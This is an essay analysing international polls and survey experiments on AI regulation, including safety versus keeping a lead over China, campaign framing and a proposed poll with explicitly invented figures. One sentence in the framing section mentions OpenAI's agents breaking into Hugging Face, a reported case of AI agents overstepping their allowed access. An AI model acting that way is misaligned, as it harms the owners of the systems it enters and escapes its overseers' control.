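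Suppose a respondent chooses a national safety rule written by the government over an international innovation rule written by technology firms. She may care about safety, but she may equally distrust technology firms or dislike international rules. Her next pair might set a safety rule written by firms against an innovation rule written by the government. Over thousands of such pairs, safety rules and innovation rules are about equally likely to be written by the government, so if people still choose safety rules more often, safety must be the reason.

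Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They had to choose one proposal from each pair, so they chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. The gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

Respondents chose 56% of the safety proposals, but this understates their preference for safety over innovation, because both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time. Of every 1,000 safety proposals, about 430 were paired with another safety proposal, and respondents necessarily chose half of those, or 215. To reach 560 in total, they must have chosen 345 of the 570 that were paired with an innovation proposal. Respondents therefore chose safety over innovation in about 61% of the pairs that offered both.

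This is still well below the 70 to 81% of people who chose caution, among those who picked a side, in American polls that said caution would mean slower innovation or progress. The gap is probably partly because safety proposals in the experiment often came with something the respondent disliked. Careless answers also pull the result toward 50%, and about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But those who passed preferred safety only slightly more strongly, so carelessness can't explain much of the gap.

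The 61% is also a share of choices, not of people. It could mean that 61% of people always choose safety, or that everybody mildly prefers it and chooses it in 61% of pairs. A politician would have more to fear from a committed majority. Lundgren and Tallberg could check which description is closer by measuring how consistently each person chose across the nine pairs.

### Where the seven publics differ

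| Country | Safety over innovation? | Who should develop the rules? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong preference | Government | International |
| Germany | Strong preference | Government | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
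| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Same direction, not statistically significant | Government | National |

Americans' views on AI safety are much like those of Britons and Germans. But the publics of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the only ones that do not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to research on trade and the environment, which finds that people's views of international cooperation reflect their country's competitive position. This is some evidence that rivalry affects opinion in the two countries, though its effect is clearer on where people want rules made than on whether they want safety.

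The Chinese result had a *p*-value of 0.072. If people in China had no preference, about 7 surveys in 100 would still show a gap at least this large by chance, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The result is weak evidence of a preference for safety, not evidence that Chinese people are indifferent. It meets that threshold without the survey weights.

The weights matter more in India, where few people with little schooling had joined the online panel, so the study counted some respondents about 17 times as much as the average one. In China, no respondent counted much more than twice as much as the average, so the Indian estimate is less certain. In the study's supplement, India's preference for safety also falls just short of statistical significance with the weights but is significant without them.

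People who saw AI as a risk, found its effects unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. Respondents' left-right political position made no difference. Those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favored safety less strongly than everyone else, but favored government rules over industry rules more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, it could help explain why governments are less cautious than their voters, since officials and advisers mostly come from that group.

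### What the experiment leaves out

Losing some innovation differs from falling behind a rival. A German who picks the safety proposal may imagine waiting longer for a better translation app. The proposals differed in their purpose and had no stated drawbacks, so she would not have read that there would be a delay, let alone that China or the United States would gain from it.

The questions about warfare come closest to testing the missing trade-off between safety and keeping pace with a rival. Before answering, respondents read about military AI's dangers and its benefits, including a battlefield advantage. They still preferred safety, by about as much as they did for the workplace and policing. But reading that AI can help an army is a weaker argument against safety rules than hearing that their own country's rules would let the enemy get it first.

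The experiment also did not include an independent standard. Respondents could choose rules from government authorities or technology firms, but not from an outside body that checks both. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

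### Britain and Canada when falling behind is the price

The research firm Public First asked voters the missing question in a survey for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September 2026. It interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The firm is not connected to the Public First political network that spent money on the American midterms, as GZERO Media (2026) noted when reporting an earlier survey.

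In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% would let their country fall behind in AI to put safety first, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) describes people willing to accept this as the largest group in several of the countries, which need not be a majority.

Nearly half of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 said the country should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Digi24 reports that caution about AI mostly crossed party lines in Canada and Europe, though it isn't quite fair to compare one candidate's voters with whole populations. The partisan divide over the race seems to be more specific to the United States than the wish for safety is.

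Falling behind also means something different in Britain or Canada. A Canadian who accepts it may picture American companies pulling further ahead, as they already have, and may not mind much. An American asked the same question is more likely to think of China. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how Canadians would feel about rules that let China take the lead.

The timing probably raised the figures. Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei called for slower development, while the warnings were in the news. In the same poll, support for pausing further development to reduce the risks ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, while 31% to 40% across the six countries wanted to continue for the sake of "significant benefits". In another British poll that month, by Opinium, 37% chose pausing the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed and 18% chose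 stopping altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

British opinion was already cautious before those warnings. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society and supports binding rules, surveyed 1,928 adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they have proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% agreed that it was important to "keep up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules". The institute also found that 89% considered independent regulation of AI important and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

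Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, and a tendency to agree may have inflated both figures. This weakens the 89% but makes the low 38% more striking. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% of the sample wanted proof of safety even if it meant slower progress, and also wanted to keep pace even if it meant lighter rules. Some of them may think that lighter rules could still include a safety test. The others must have agreed with two conflicting statements, a kind of ambivalence that American pollsters have not yet measured.

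A 2024 survey by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, found a much closer division. In Britain, 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed and 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, the think tank gave a reason for speed, which made it sound attractive. In the same survey, 56% thought policymakers should be cautious about creating new laws, so the word "cautious" evidently appeals to people whether it applies to technology or to regulation.

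British support for caution was 43% in 2024 and 53% in 2026, but the questions were too different to show that it grew. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence* is better evidence of opinion at the end of 2024, at least on whether to regulate AI at all. NatCen, a British research organization that recruits its panel at random, found that 72% supported laws on AI, though its question mentioned no trade-off. Two months later, the campaign group ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82% wanted the state's AI safety institute to test advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which is a research body rather than a campaign group, also found 82% support for mandatory testing.

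Britons may also want to compete for a different reason from Americans. Fewer than a quarter of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents disagreed that the government should put British AI companies first, even if that meant doing without more powerful foreign products. Supporters of that policy want Britain to depend less on other countries, but they don't necessarily want it to beat them. A strict safety test that also applied to American models might suit them.

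### Australia and the European Union

Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that the most popular option among Australians was a balanced approach that "keeps people safe and enables innovation", the combination that Colson called a third way. When pollsters removed that option and offered only minimal or strict rules, 69% chose strict rules, more than in the previous survey. Neither of these options mentioned other countries, and Minderoo, an Australian charity, campaigns for safe AI. Still, the two questions together show which rules people choose when the balanced option they prefer is removed, which most single polls cannot show.

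Survey questions in the European Union have usually presented slower development as the downside of regulating AI. *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* reports on an October 2025 YouGov survey of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. Between 55% and 73% in each country thought it more important for governments to put "effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". Between 11% and 20% preferred that companies develop the technology freely, even with less regulation.

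In most of the seven European countries, people considered European technology firms inferior to Chinese ones, and only 5% to 13% considered them superior to firms from either China or the United States. So believing they are behind does not seem to make people impatient with regulation. But the most common view in every country was that European firms could compete with American ones, which is far too optimistic for frontier AI. People who underestimate how far behind they are may also underestimate the harm a further delay would do.

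Politicians in both places have been moving the other way. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but 18 months after winning the 2024 election it had not proposed a bill, as Parker complained. The European Union's AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones several obligations for high-risk systems, according to Social Europe. The United States has a similar gap between cautious voters and a hurried government, although the Trump administration is trying to stay ahead while European leaders are trying to catch up.

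### People can like AI and still want rules

Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 31% to 36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the western European countries.

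A nine-country survey reported in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* found a similar divide. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

Germans are much less gloomy about AI than Americans, but they support regulating it almost as strongly. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, average agreement that AI needs regulation was 5.3 out of 7 in Germany and 5.4 in the United States. This suggests that gloom is not the main source of support. Fear plays some part, since within countries, people who see AI as a risk want more regulation. Differences between countries must also have other causes, such as how people expect their government to treat any new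 technology.

People seem to worry more about AI than about rivalry between countries. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria, about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third named the development of AI, more than named geopolitical rivalries, GZERO Media reported in June 2026. Some of those people could be worried that a hostile country will use AI, so the poll doesn't show how they would choose between safety and keeping up with rival countries.

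### What surveys can show in China

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7. They also had the clearest preference for government rules over industry rules. Both answers are ones the Chinese government would favor, since it regulates AI closely and keeps its companies under control.

Chinese respondents' answers were also unusually alike. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.0 in China and between 1.4 and 2.0 in the other six countries. People in China may agree more about regulation, or many may have given the answer that seemed safest. They also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales.

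The choices between proposals are more trustworthy than the ratings. A respondent who approves of everything still has to pick one of two proposals, and because each combines three features, nobody can tell from a single choice which feature she objected to. The preference for national rules is useful evidence that respondents weren't only repeating the official line. Xi Jinping has promoted a global initiative on AI governance since 2023, so someone repeating that line could well have chosen international rules. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a respondent might also have chosen national rules to show confidence in her own government.

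There is less earlier evidence. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Eighty-five percent thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 80% expected AI to do society more good than harm. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large systems and 43% opposed it, whereas American polls on similar proposals a year earlier had found majorities in favor. These students were an elite group, and they answered before the events that have since changed the debate elsewhere.

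Corvino and Li acknowledge that the questions about regulation and cooperation were the politically sensitive ones. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and some may have worried that someone would connect the IDs to their answers. The main result, majority support for regulation, would be wrong only if roughly 35 or more of every 100 students had agreed without meaning it, which is over 40% of those who agreed. That seems like a lot for a question about technology policy, though no one has measured the actual share.

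The Communist Party treats AI as essential to China's modernization, so students had little to gain by telling a stranger that they wanted to halt it. If fear affected their answers, it more likely hid some support for a pause than created it. An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing, had found a similar level of support. According to Corvino and Li, 27% of its respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. But in China, as in the West, far more people want rules than want development to stop. In the same survey, 91% thought an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for large models in social services.

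Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding their views. They show a random half of the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government should slow down AI". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has said whether they do. If only 25% agree when asked openly, roughly 15% of the public are hiding their opinion.

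Censorship also affects what people know, and a list experiment would not correct for that. Someone who has read little about AI accidents at Chinese companies can answer honestly and still see less need for safety rules than she would with a freer press. None of these surveys included a question on whether people in China would accept falling behind the United States for the sake of safety, so they cannot show whether the Chinese public would tolerate the sacrifice that pollsters describe to American voters.

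## How to put the trade-off to voters

Politicians and pollsters rarely say how long a safety standard would delay American companies or how much ground China would gain. Instead, they frame the issue, describing it in a way that draws attention to some parts and away from others. Four frames were common in 2025 and 2026, and each fits some polls much better than others.

### Four frames and the polls behind them

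Leading the Future built its campaign on the claim that AI regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. When it launched in August 2025, it promised in a press release to support candidates who would "ensure America leads the world in AI innovation" (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). In its mission statement, it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, 2026, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*). Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, asked who should manage AI's effects on jobs and children: "The United States or China?" (Semafor, November 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Before the Texas primary in March 2026, the network ran an ad praising a congressional candidate's support for technology investment to "defeat China".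 According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad didn't explicitly mention AI, perhaps because the network thought a message about China would appeal to voters more.

This frame fits RAND's finding that most Americans want to lead, and the 14-point rise in support for fast development after New Majority's respondents heard about China. It leaves out that limits still had more support. The Institute for Family Studies also tested Sacks's call to help American companies win, remove red tape and build more AI infrastructure, without naming him. Only 35% of voters agreed, while 21% disagreed and 44% took neither side.

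Talk of a race may work better on officials than on voters. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly AI companies adopted the language of national security when they advised the White House on its Action Plan.

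Gallup's 80% and Quinnipiac's 86% come from framing the trade-off as safety before speed. The research firm Engagious tested scripts that use this frame on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026, using dials to record reactions as people listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard, and saw a sizable improvement. It published no figures for the improvement, and it changed another argument at the same time, so the story may not explain all of it.

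In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for testing without first persuading voters to worry about catastrophe. But this approach does not address China, and some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself.

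A third frame presents safe AI as the way to win. In early 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that powerful AI needs safeguards and "cannot fall into the wrong hands". He was commenting on an AI Policy Institute poll in which 69% of voters in closely fought House districts prioritized keeping AI from enemies. The frame also fits the views of the at least 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted both standards and competition with China. Like Colson's third way, it leaves out what to do if a test lets China catch up, and opponents of strict rules can use it too. Semafor reported that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran ads in late 2025 asking lawmakers for AI standards to protect children and jobs. A politician who uses this frame should say which tests the law would require and who could block a release.

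Others say America should slow down only together with its rivals. The AI company staff who signed the July 2026 statement wanted an international effort, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a joint moratorium on superintelligence. This approach addresses the conservative men's worry, and Engagious found that most of the men who raised that worry supported a binding international agreement.

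In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv found broader support for such agreements. In mid-2024 they ran a conjoint experiment with 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, India and Japan. Respondents preferred agreements that many countries joined and ones with some means of enforcement. Every option was international, so the experiment can't show whether people would want national rules in the meantime.

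American voters are less united when a pollster offers the option of acting alone. Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. That doesn't necessarily contradict Engagious, since a Republican could dislike sharing decisions with allies but want a treaty that restrains China. The frame's weakest point is the word "only". At least 24% of New Majority's respondents wanted limits on American AI even though they didn't trust China's rulers to keep an agreement. And if an audit would shorten the United States' lead by only a few days, the country has little reason to wait for Beijing before requiring it.

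### Experiments with messages about rivals

An experiment can isolate the effect of a frame by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking everyone the same question. Comparing separate polls doesn't isolate it, because they also differ in their dates, samples and other wording. The most useful experiment here would show some Americans a message about racing China, then ask all participants whether they support independent safety standards. Few researchers seem to have done exactly that, but several have tested something close.

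GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment within a survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group then read an article urging the country to invest heavily to stay ahead. Two others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Musk and the other with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. A fourth group read no article. All of them rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even at the cost of some American advantages.

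The article about staying ahead hardly changed opinion. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which is probably a change in the average rating, not a loss of 27 supporters in every 100. The experiment may understate the effect of a message about the race, because the introduction had already told everyone about the race, including the group given no article.

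The experiment also showed that many people don't see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between answers to the two questions was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy perfectly predicted opposition to the other. People who read the article quoting Musk were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives.

In a more recent experiment, in December 2025, researchers asked 2,911 adults in Britain how important it was for the country to develop its own AI capabilities. A random third got that question, another third got it with the words "before China does", and the rest were asked about relying on American technology. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that 53% answered "extremely" or "very" important to the neutral version, 55% to the China version and 63% to the American version. With about 925 people per version, a two-point difference could easily be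 chance, but a ten-point one almost certainly isn't.

Mentioning China seems to have made opinion more divided. The share answering "extremely important" rose from 25% to 32%, while the share answering "not very important at all" rose from 7% to 10%. Among people who voted for the right-wing party Reform UK in 2024, the share answering "extremely" or "very" important rose from 50% to 70%. Among Green voters, it fell from 39% to 31%. Diffusion concluded that naming the wrong competitor backfires, but each version probably had only about 55 Green voters, far too few to establish that. The question also measured how much people wanted British AI, and people who want it very much may also want it tested.

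In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested how arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government regulation affected support for AI rules. They ran the study in six countries, including the United States and China, between April and August 2024. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation had the largest effect, and it reduced support. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes or specify whether the costs included falling behind a rival.

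The closest test of that drawback is a survey about other kinds of technology regulation. *Public Support for technology regulation* (Kuo and Gallego, 2023) surveyed 3,500 people in each of five European Union countries about six policies, such as giving workers more say over new technology. Randomly assigned groups read that a policy could protect vulnerable workers, that it could harm the economy or consumers, both, or neither. For two of the policies, the harm was slower growth and a country "less economically competitive compared to other countries". For the other four, it was higher prices or worse service. Reading about the harm reduced support, and reading about protecting workers increased it slightly. When people read both arguments, the one about harm had the larger effect. Again, the presentation gives no effect sizes.

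If AI safety standards work the same way, their supporters can expect to lose some support when opponents bring up China. They would be wise to test how much before a campaign begins. A good experiment would also include a message that praises AI without mentioning China, because messages about the race usually promise prosperity too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of their 2,142 American respondents about AI's environmental benefits, and that alone reduced support for regulation.

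Warnings about China can also do harm outside AI policy. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* reports an experiment in which stories portraying China as a threat increased support for hawkish foreign policy and increased resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. The stories weren't about AI, but a campaign that wants voters to fear losing to China should take that risk seriously.

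### A question with numbers in it

"Even if it slows development" leaves respondents to guess how long the delay would be and whether China would gain from it. "Slows innovation" is just as vague. In focus groups for TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), Californians' descriptions of what innovation meant to them included cheaper groceries, lower energy bills and easier access to doctors. People who accept slower innovation may therefore have different sacrifices in mind, such as cheaper groceries or missiles.

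A pollster could state the delay and the loss of the lead, and vary both at random:

> A proposed law would require independent experts to test the most capable AI systems before release. American companies would release new systems [six / twelve] months later than planned. The United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, and China would close [none / three months / six months] of that gap. Would you support or oppose this law?

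Each respondent would see one of the six versions. The delay and the loss need separate numbers because an American delay might slow China's companies too.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the lead lost | Support with a six-month delay | Support with a twelve-month delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Three months | 67% | 63% | 65% |
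| Six months | 50% | 46% | 48% |

The break-even is the loss at which support falls to 50%. In the last column, support falls from 65% at three months to 48% at six, or about 5.7 points a month. If it falls steadily between those two points, it reaches 50% about 2.6 months after the three-month mark, which puts the break-even near 5.6 months. With 1,000 respondents at each of the three levels, the margin of error would be about half a month either way before weighting.

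These invented voters care much more about the lead than about the delay. Support for the law falls by only four points when the delay doubles from six months to twelve, but by 15 when three months of the lead are lost. A politician facing them could defend a long testing period if China didn't gain from it. A pollster who asked only about slower development could not discover this.

The table also shows how many supporters each loss would drive away. Assuming that no voter likes the law more when the loss is larger, 20% of these voters oppose it even if the lead is safe, 15% stop supporting it between no loss and three months, and 17% between three months and six. The other 48% would accept losing six of the seven months. In another country, support might be 80%, 78% and 75% at the same three levels. Voters in both countries might give similar answers to an "even if" question, but a campaign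 about China would threaten the law only in the first.

Politicians could then see which disagreements between experts matter to voters. If one expert thinks a standard would shorten the lead by one month and another thinks five, support in the example would be about 75% under the first estimate and 54% under the second, so most voters would back the law either way. If Sacks could show that it would shorten the lead by more than six months, most would oppose it.

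This question has its own bias, because it describes the law's drawbacks precisely but mentions no benefit. The pollster could correct that by also varying how much the tests would reduce the risk of a serious accident, say by a tenth or by half. Economists use a similar method, contingent valuation, to estimate what people would pay for safety. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, asked Swedes about eight ways to protect vulnerable road users, to see whether the value people place on safety depends on the measure that provides it. A pollster should also ask about audits and government approval separately, since voters might give up more of the lead for one than for the other.

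### Whether voters can judge months of a lead

Most voters don't know what a month of the lead is worth, and many would doubt the seven months in the question because they think China is ahead. People asked to put a value on safety measures also often give similar answers for small and large amounts. A voter who reads "three months" may notice only that China would gain, and might give the same answer for "six months". The curve would then be too flat, and its break-even point would mean little.

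A pollster can test whether respondents are paying attention to the numbers by adding a version of the question in which the United States would fall two years behind China. If support hardly dropped even then, respondents were probably ignoring the numbers. Asking beforehand which country is ahead would also show whether people who doubt the seven-month figure answer differently.

Another solution is to brief people first. In the Maryland survey, most people still wanted government tests after reading the arguments against them. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* reports that more information increased support for privacy protections from 81% to 86%, for civil rights protections from 73% to 80% and for anti-discrimination rules from 73% to 78%. That information may have been one-sided, since the report also calls it "messaging". These surveys are good evidence that people can still support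 AI rules after learning more about them, but they can't show whether people can understand a seven-month lead.

To find out, the pollster could brief a random half of the sample before asking the new question. The briefing would explain what the tests are meant to prevent and what the lead has meant in practice, such as how soon Chinese companies matched particular American models. Advisers who agree with Sacks and advisers who agree with Amodei should approve the text. If the break-even were 5.6 months without the briefing and three months with it, supporters of standards would know that their majority could shrink as voters learned more. If the two figures were similar, the objection that voters don't understand the numbers would be much weaker.

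Briefed respondents would still differ from most voters, who don't read a balanced summary of the issues before voting. A politician trying to win the next election needs the unbriefed result, while the briefed result is better for learning what voters would think after a long public debate.

Voters also need to know less than the objection implies. They only have to say how much of the lead they would give up for more safety, and an engineer has no special authority on that. Estimating how many months of delay a test would cause is a job for people who study the industry.

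Candidates could use numbers in their speeches without waiting for such a poll. "This test takes sixty days, and we are seven months ahead" gives voters more information than a promise of guardrails. It might also appeal to conservatives, who were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in Engagious's focus groups. Being so exact is risky, because opponents will quote the sixty days back if the first test takes six months.
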